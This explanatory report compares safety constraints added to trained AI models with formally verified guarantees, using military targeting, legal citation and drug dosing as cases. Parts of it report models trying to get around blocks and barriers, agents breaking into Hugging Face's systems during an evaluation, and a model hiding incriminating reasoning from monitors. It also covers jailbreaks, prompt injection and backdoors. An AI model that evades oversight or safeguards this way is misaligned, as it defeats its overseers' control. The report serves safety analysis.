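# Constraints added after training versus guarantees built into the design of military, legal and medical AI

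## What the two approaches are and what "guarantee" means

Armed forces, law firms and hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, draft court filings and advise on drug doses. People who do this work must follow certain ethical and legal rules, which still apply when software does part of the job. Engineers and ethicists disagree about how to make the software follow them. One school adds constraints to a finished AI model through more training, written instructions, and programs that screen inputs and outputs. When someone finds a failure, the developers patch it. The other school wants to build the rule into a part of the design that engineers can prove things about, so that the system cannot carry out the forbidden action at all. In this debate, a constraint is a rule on what a system may do, as opposed to the goal it pursues. For example, if a system's goal is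 to find enemy artillery, a rule against targeting hospitals is a constraint.

A weapon system must not attack a protected site such as a hospital, a legal drafting tool must not cite a case that does not exist, and a dosing system must not give a dose above the limit. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning that they require that something bad never happens. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it.

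The duties differ more in the facts they depend on. Each refers to a predicate, a yes-or-no condition that somebody or something has to evaluate. Checking whether a dose exceeds 10 milligrams means comparing two numbers. Checking whether a case exists means searching a register of judgments. Checking whether a building is a hospital means judging from imagery and reports that may be old or wrong.

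The question is more pressing in these fields than in most. Nobody can undo a strike on a hospital or a fatal overdose. A fabricated citation is easier to correct if the judge or opposing counsel catches it, though a client can lose a case over one. Developers also do not have to invent the rules, because the law of armed conflict already protects hospitals, courts hold lawyers answerable for what they file, and prescribers work to dose limits. Some military and medical equipment must pass certification before use, whereas law licenses lawyers but does not certify their drafting software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point to aircraft and medical devices and argue that AI systems on which as much depends should meet standards at least as strict.

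### How a model is trained, and where a constraint can sit

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases in which developers set them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which makes it a powerful autocomplete. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, strengthens the behaviour the developers want and suppresses the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training technique, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Training only makes the model less likely to invent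 a legal case, and no engineer can point to a rule in the weights that forbids it.

These fields also use systems other than language models. A drone may run a controller that learned by trial and error, guided by rewards, and an infusion pump may run hand-written code. But constraints can be placed at much the same points in all of them, from the training data to the machinery.

The innermost place to add safety measures is the training data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered 600 billion tokens with a safety classifier, rewrote harmful web pages as explanations of why the content is harmful, and mixed in dialogues in which an assistant refuses. Attacks on their model, which has 1.7 billion weights and is small by current standards, still succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8% without these measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) goes further. It argues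 that a model can pick up unsafe behaviour even from harmless-looking text, and its method inserts short reflections about safety between the sentences of the training corpus. This also lowered attack success in models of the same size.

The next method is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A developer who wants a legal drafting tool to stop inventing cases can train it on examples in which the right answer is that no authority was found.

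Instructions need no training. The operator writes the rule into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this layer on its own by giving ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas under four conditions: no ethical text, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, and a short "first, do no harm" prompt. The other nine models graded each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria. The WHO text produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but it cut the score of Llama-3-8B from 1.57 to 1.25. The "first, do no harm" prompt lowered the overall score of five of the ten. The grades reward answers that discuss consent, risk and fairness well and do not count broken rules, so they are indirect evidence about dose limits. The same text helped one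 model and hurt another, and no one could have known which without testing them.

A filter is a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that blocks some inputs or outputs of a model. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which presents a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on military doctrine, suggests training small models solely as filters, to flag doctrinal violations in a larger system's plans.

A runtime enforcer sits further out, between the model and its tools or actuators. It monitors the running system and blocks or replaces actions that would break the rule. The best-known military proposal is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes it as suppressing, restricting or transforming an autonomous system's lethal output until it falls within what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. A simpler legal equivalent is a script that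 searches a case database for every citation in a draft and holds the filing back if any citation isn't found.

The last place to set a limit is the control software, the code that turns the pump's motor or opens the weapon's release. The program can include a dose limit that no outside command can switch off, provided the operating system keeps other software from overwriting it.

Training data, fine-tuning and instructions change what a model tends to produce, while filters, enforcers and control software act on its output without changing the model. An enforcer on a drug pump stops an excessive dose whether the cause was a training flaw, a malicious prompt or a nurse's typing error. But it can act only on the information it receives, which may be the dose without any details about the patient.

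### Two questions in one

In public debate, people usually contrast constraints added after training with constraints built in from the start. Aydin and colleagues draw this contrast, likening post-training to lipstick on a pig and recalling that nuclear engineers learned from disasters such as Chernobyl not to rely on external safety devices around an inherently unsafe reactor. They propose rewriting the training corpus so that a model learns values together with knowledge from the first token onward, partly by recasting texts as the experience of a single first-person narrator.

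The reactor comparison is weaker than it seems. Engineers can calculate the physics that makes a reactor safe by design, but nobody can derive from a model's training corpus what the model will do in a given case. A model trained on a better corpus may well follow the rule more often, but this has to be tested, just as it would for a model that learned the rule late. Aydin and colleagues offer a proposal without an experiment, and they acknowledge that early training may turn out to be one more layer of protection rather than a solution on its own.

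The popular contrast combines two separate questions: when and where the constraint enters the system, and whether confidence in it rests on measurement or proof. All four combinations of answers exist.

| | Confidence rests on measurement | Confidence rests on proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint added to a finished model** | Refusals taught by fine-tuning | A shield put around a trained agent |
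| **Constraint present from the start** | Values taught from the first stage of training | Verified control software |

The popular contrast between the two approaches leaves out the shield, which can be added after training and still carry a guarantee. Engineers compute a shield in advance from a mathematical description of the environment, and at runtime it keeps the system out of any state from which a violation is unavoidable. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) requires only mild assumptions about the learning agent's inputs and outputs, and none about its inner workings. One version sits behind the agent, corrects any unsafe action and leaves the rest unchanged. A team could fit such a shield to an agent that somebody else had trained with no thought of safety, and the proof would still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues, who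 want proofs for far more ambitious systems, likewise leave open how developers produced the AI at the core.

The standard example of verified control software is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers used formal verification, which means proving by mathematics or exhaustive automated checking that a design meets its specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* justifies this effort by explaining that testing can reveal bugs, but a proof can show that there are none of the kind it covers.

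In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) explain the difference between the two approaches. Training against a behaviour can strongly discourage it and still leave a non-zero probability that it occurs, whereas a formal invariant is a claim that a condition cannot arise within the modelled system. They want to combine the two, using machine-checkable ethical properties both to shape a model's training and to screen its actions. But they concede that current techniques cannot realistically verify the internals of an arbitrary language model, so they attach the proofs to the parts around it, such as its interfaces and tool calls.

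The two schools disagree mainly about how a constraint is enforced, so this report defines the terms on that basis. An added constraint is one that developers impose on an already trained model through fine-tuning, instructions or filters. Critics call this post-hoc patching. A built-in constraint is one that the structure of the whole system enforces, so that the system cannot carry out a forbidden action as long as stated assumptions hold. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions while the system runs, is therefore built in even if developers add it last. Values taught in pre-training fit neither definition, and their advocates have the same burden of proof as anyone who relies on tests.

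### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that, under a stated model and stated assumptions, a stated property holds in every case or fails with at most a stated probability. The property must be exact enough for a machine to check, and in that form it is called the specification. For the infusion pump, the specification is that it delivers no more than *L* millilitres in any period of sixty minutes. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment used in the proof. For the pump, it might describe a motor that moves a fixed volume of fluid with each turn and turns only on command. The assumptions cover everything else, including that the processor works, that the value entered for *L* suits this patient, and that the bag holds the concentration printed on its label.

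If a pharmacist loads a bag at double strength, the pump still stays within *L*, but the patient receives twice the intended dose. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the drug's concentration is false.

Guarantees for the other duties have the same limit. A proof that a drone never releases a weapon on coordinates marked as protected does not cover a hospital that nobody marked. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) concede that a shield, their own technique, can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. For citations, the world model is little more than a list of judgments. Checking against the list excludes invented cases as long as the list is complete and accurate, but it does not establish whether a real case supports the argument.

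A guarantee depends on its assumptions, so a serious one lists them. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the ARM version) are correct, that the hardware works and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. It does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The foundation argues that such a list is a strength, because reviewers can focus on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines, and it acknowledges that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world.

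The word "verified" on a product tells a buyer little by itself, because it can mean that a program never divides by zero or that it does exactly what its specification allows. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick suggests asking how strong the proved property is, how closely the model matches reality, and what the proof assumes. Some configurations of the seL4 kernel have not been verified, so a hospital supplier who downloads it does not necessarily get a verified version.

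Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is a proof that, if the assumptions hold, every behaviour the model allows satisfies the property. A weaker guarantee is a proof that, if the assumptions hold, the probability of a violation is at most some number ε. Engineers settle for the weaker guarantee when the environment includes things like gusts of wind or failing sensors, because requiring safety against every conceivable event would keep the machine from flying.

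If the world model may be wrong, a proof that covers all cases provides only this second grade of guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably keeps the rule in the model will keep it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, the same proof gives 99.9% assurance if the chance of error per step is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand.

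The lowest grade is an estimate from tests, which many engineers would not call a guarantee. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. That is enough for many purposes, but it depends on the tests being a fair sample of later use, which they are not if someone is choosing inputs to make the system fail. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at 9, and count only level 8 and above as strong.

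Authors do not always distinguish these grades of guarantee. Yang and colleagues propose a procedure that picks the best ethical prompt for each model, and they say it guarantees a worst-case floor, meaning that the model's score on any ethical principle never falls more than 0.1 below its score without a prompt. The floor follows arithmetically from the selection rule, but it bounds only an average over a set of benchmark questions, as scored by other language models. A model could stay above the floor and still recommend a lethal dose in one of the four hundred answers.

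## The case for constraints added after training

The companies that build large language models rely mostly on constraints added after training, and they defend these with measured failure rates instead of proofs. They argue that people state most ethical rules in ordinary language, and that only systems that have learned from language can apply such rules to cases nobody foresaw. They accept that these systems make mistakes, but argue that developers can find and fix them quickly, and that several imperfect layers of protection can together reduce the failure rate to an acceptable level.

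OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its traffic, and later detection and disruption of abusers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added sandboxes, sealed computing environments that contain a model during research. A sandbox is closer to a built-in constraint, so even OpenAI does not rely entirely on training and filters.

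### How developers add a constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common form of preference-based fine-tuning. Suppose a lawyer asks a drafting tool for authority on an obscure point. The model writes two answers, one citing a case that does not exist and the other reporting that it found nothing, and a reviewer marks the second as better. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that reviewers prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is A's score minus B's. If A scores two points higher, that probability is 88%.

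When developers train the language model to score higher, they add a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that score well only because the reward model's training data contained nothing like them. Training the language model this way changes only its weights and does not involve looking anything up, so if reviewers cannot tell a real citation from a plausible fake, the model learns to write plausible fakes.

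Training on written principles replaces some of these human judgments with a text. In a common version, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewrite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model its Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, through a large and varied set of examples that apply the principles to real situations. OpenAI also trains its models to follow its policies while they reason at length before answering. Developers can edit a principle faster than they can collect new judgments, and outsiders can read it if the developers publish it.

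*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains classifiers as filters. The developers write a constitution, a plain-English list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids advice on obtaining restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these, and disguise some with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Finally, they add harmless text and fine-tune language models to tell permitted material from forbidden material.

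Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. After every token, the output classifier updated its estimate of how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if that probability crossed a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless answers.

A hospital could write a constitution for a prescribing assistant in the same way. Software could enforce a maximum dose by comparing two numbers, but a classifier could help with rules that can't be checked this way, such as "do not reassure a patient whose symptoms need urgent care".

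### Rules in ordinary language

Many of the most important duties in these fields resemble that last rule. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers must not mislead a court, and doctors must prescribe what suits the individual patient. No list of cases settles what counts as excessive, misleading or suitable. The people who wrote these rules left that judgment to trained professionals.

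Software that applies such a rule has to apply its wording to situations its makers never described. A list of forbidden phrases misses paraphrases, but learned systems do better. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 attempted jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data, some of them entirely new, and the classifiers stopped about 95%.

OpenAI tried something similar with the model itself, using tests it built after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. In one test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the testers record whether the agent tries to get around the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another, where the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

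The evidence shows that learned systems often apply ordinary language correctly to new cases. It does not show that only learned systems can do this, and a different technique might one day do the same. But engineers have no other software today that does it across open-ended text, and that is enough for the developers' practical argument. A more serious gap is that these tests cover only weapons information and the conduct of computer agents. A classifier that recognises disguised questions about nerve agents may be much worse at recognising a misleading legal argument.

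### How well the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 of them were active, and they had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no submission obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not usable as a product.

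The researchers then built a practical version with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds, and tested it on chemical weapons questions. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model that had only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time once the classifiers were added, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The results come from different systems, since people attacked the prototype while the practical version faced automated attacks. Anthropic also acknowledges that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

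Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the connection between the prompt and the answer, because separate classifiers scored each one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but needed 50% more computation. To reduce that, they put a classifier that needed less computation in front of it, and then replaced that first classifier with a probe. A probe calculates a score as a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while producing each token, so it adds almost no computation.

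Participants in the new round of attacks tried to get the model to answer eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
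| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month and, by Anthropic's estimate, adds about 1% to computing cost. If a hospital group sent it 10,000 questions a day, it would refuse about five, compared with 38 extra refusals with the 2025 version. A hospital might see more refusals, because Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

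The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Results for current models

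Developers publish broader results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also measured resistance to prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions for an agent that reads it. On its own tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, an outside company, used 1,810 selected attacks with up to 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to a law firm whose tool reads documents from opposing parties, because an attacker can try more than once.

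In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and a wrongful refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. For a sense of scale, an older card lists a harmless response rate of 98.76%, with a margin of 0.29 points, for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

Companies chose most of these tests themselves, so independent checks are stronger evidence. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Added constraints can therefore be strong, but a buyer cannot assume every leading product has strong ones.

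In medicine, OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither this test nor MedConstBench counts broken rules.

### The arithmetic of layers

Supporters of added constraints don't claim that a single filter is enough. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters only if it lines up with holes in the others.

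Suppose two filters each miss 1% of forbidden outputs, and either can block an output alone. Their combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second filter also lets through. If their errors are independent, that share is 1%, so together they miss 0.01%, or one forbidden output in ten thousand. If the share is 30%, they miss 0.3%. If both filters miss the same outputs, the share is 100%, and the second filter does not reduce the 1% miss rate.

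Sharma and colleagues published figures that allow a rough version of this calculation. In a sample of attacks from their bounty programme, safety training alone let through about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier caught about three quarters of the attacks that passed the other two layers, which is a real contribution but far below the 99% that a reader might expect from multiplying small numbers.

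Layers often fail together because their errors share a cause. Two dosing filters trained on adult prescriptions may both miss the same overdose for a child. Attackers add to the problem by searching for inputs that pass every layer. Developers can reduce the overlap by using different kinds of layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. They also found that the mixed pair stopped more attacks than the two classifiers, which used more compute. The layers in a mixed pair are still not necessarily independent, so both may miss the same attack.

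Training and instructions can overlap in the same way. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Written instructions on when to ask the user for approval cut the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps the newer model had already learned in training most of what the instructions could add.

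Filters arranged in a cascade do not multiply protection. A fast filter checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick first step discarded most candidates. The design saves computing and reduces false alarms, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage independently misses 1% of attacks, the cascade misses about 2%. Developers therefore set the first stage to err on the side of flagging. In Anthropic's final system, it sends about 5.5% of traffic onward.

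### Repair, and the charge of patching

Critics describe all this as patching, in which developers wait for a failure, cover it and wait for the next. Developers can answer that every safety-critical industry learns from failures, and that frequent repair is a sign that an industry takes safety seriously. When an airliner crashes, investigators publish the cause and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of that type. Makers of medical devices recall products and correct them after injuries.

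OpenAI followed this pattern after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, tightened isolation and monitoring, and designed a test based on the incident. The test gives a model extremely hard hacking tasks and places a tempting target in the surrounding equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match this test, although it penalised cheating in general.

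Repairs can also be very effective against the technique that prompted them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* covers attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning to train a copy. Automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards.

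One weakness of the comparison with aviation is that an aircraft must meet certification standards before it carries passengers. Engineers can also often calculate whether a redesigned aircraft part is safe, as they can with nuclear reactors, whereas developers can only test a retrained model. OpenAI, for example, reruns the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Learning from incidents also requires them to happen first, which is hard to accept when one could be a strike on a hospital. People paid to attack the models are therefore very important to the developers' case, because they produce failures without harming anyone.

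The industry has begun to build shared procedures for this work. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Like CVSS, the standard severity rating for software flaws, it rates severity, scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and to use. The draft covers cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Law and medicine would need their own scales, because a failure such as an invented legal precedent doesn't give anyone a new capability.

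### What developers concede

Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presents a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev argues that human language is so rich that checks based on a finite set of rules are endlessly ambiguous. Ordinary language is attractive for stating rules because it is open-ended, but this also helps people evade them. He recommends constant attacks by friendly testers, continuous updates and fast recovery, so that new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. This approach suits a company facing criminals, but it doesn't help a doctor who asks an ordinary question and receives a wrong dose.

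Developers also accept that their tests have limits. OpenAI states that the absence of attacks in its planted-target test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove the constraints that earlier training added.

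Filters can also disrupt honest users' work. OpenAI warns that its monitors may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A similar pause could be more serious in an emergency department, where it could delay treatment.

A layer can also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls this written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The same model broke fewer restrictions in other tests, so the trained layer became stronger while the monitoring layer meant to catch its failures became weaker.

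## The case for guarantees built into the design

Tests of a finished model show how often it failed on the inputs tested. Supporters of built-in constraints want to know whether any input would make it fail, which they argue testing can't settle.

### Why tests are not enough

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token prompts, so testers see almost none of them. Testing a sample can still bound the failure rate, but a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion, and would have to start again after retraining the model.

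Even test results from a fair sample can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help from its test driver. This is good evidence about road conditions during the test, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. An AI system might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

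Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone with access to the training process could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for forbidden behaviour, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find. An army whose enemy is searching for such a trigger can take little assurance from a low average failure rate.

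*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) states the problem in terms of logic. A claim that a program is safe covers every possible run, which makes it a "for every" claim, or Π₁. One unsafe run refutes it, but safe runs can't establish it unless they cover every case. The claim that a proof of safety exists is a "there is" claim, or Σ₁, so a single valid proof establishes it. The paper adds conditions for relying on that proof, including that the proof checker must accept only valid proofs and that the model engineers proved safe must match the system they deployed.

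Dalrymple and colleagues point to what regulators demand before an aircraft or medical device enters service, whereas defenders of added constraints compare their repairs to the way aviation learns from crashes. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, AI developers should have to show that their system is safe enough, and that society should set the limit, for example as a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Bridge engineers calculate loads and safety margins but do not prove that a bridge can never fall, so the comparison supports a demand for calculated bounds on risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues accept as guarantees.

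### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model predicts what could happen as a result of an action. The specification defines whether those consequences are acceptable, or how much risk of a bad outcome is tolerable. The verifier uses the world model and the specification to check the AI system and produces a certificate, which may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit the longer the computer runs.

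Engineers can check a fixed dose limit without describing the patient, but they need a world model to check that the drug never reaches a toxic level in the blood. Suppose a drug spreads through 30 to 50 litres of fluid, depending on the patient, and becomes toxic above 0.5 milligrams per litre. For a dose of *D* milligrams, this simple world model outputs a peak concentration between *D*/50 and *D*/30 milligrams per litre. The verifier has to assume the worst case, 30 litres, so it certifies doses up to 15 milligrams. If one patient in a thousand has less than 30 litres, the verifier can certify only that a 15-milligram dose has at most a 0.1% chance of being toxic.

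The example contains two kinds of uncertainty that Dalrymple and colleagues want every world model to handle. The range from 30 to 50 litres has no probabilities, so the verifier must allow for every value in it. The rate of one patient in a thousand is a probability, and it carries through to the final figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The ranking for the verifier includes fuzzing, in which an automated tool tries many inputs and adapts them to the system's responses.

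| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standardised tests |
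| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks interpret some terms | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
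| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failure seems likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same search, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

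The plain-English constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers fits level 2 of the specification ladder. A dose limit and a check that a cited case exists fit level 3. A rule against misleading a court would probably need level 4 or above. A neural network would then determine what counts as misleading, and the proof would depend on its output.

Engineers can write a world model by hand for a well-understood system, as they have for aircraft controllers. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program and having experts audit it. The model can list everything a nurse might do, even though nobody can predict exactly what a nurse will do, and the system must be safe in each case. They also propose monitors that check during use whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup controller that takes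 over if they don't. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

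Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the late 1990s. The producer of a program supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. They want to extend this to physical machines. Tamper-resistant chips would stop a drone from flying, or a DNA synthesiser from running, unless the machine received a valid proof that the action met its specification. An attacker who wanted to release an engineered virus would then face a separate check at each stage, from designing the virus to dispersing it by drone.

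Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They apply this to computers, which have a finite number of states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find.

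This holds as a claim about which proofs exist, since checking every state of a finite machine would itself be a proof. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, so the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. Failing to find one therefore does not show that the system has a flaw. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that some idealised programs with unlimited memory are safe even though a given set of axioms cannot prove it. The argument establishes that only proof gives certainty, but leaves open whether people can obtain the proofs they need.

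Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find the proofs that such guarantees require. AI programs proved 56.5% of a set of theorems in one widely used proof language in 2020, and a later program reached 82.6% in 2022. Splitting a proof into parts shortens the search. If each symbol could take two values, a proof of 40 symbols would have about a trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols would have about two million between them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a complete checker for that language takes about 300 lines of code. AI could write both the code and the proof, provided it did not write the checker.

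Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and other tools would translate what they had learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to translate its own knowledge this way might already have to be an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, they suggest, a second AI could study the first one's network.

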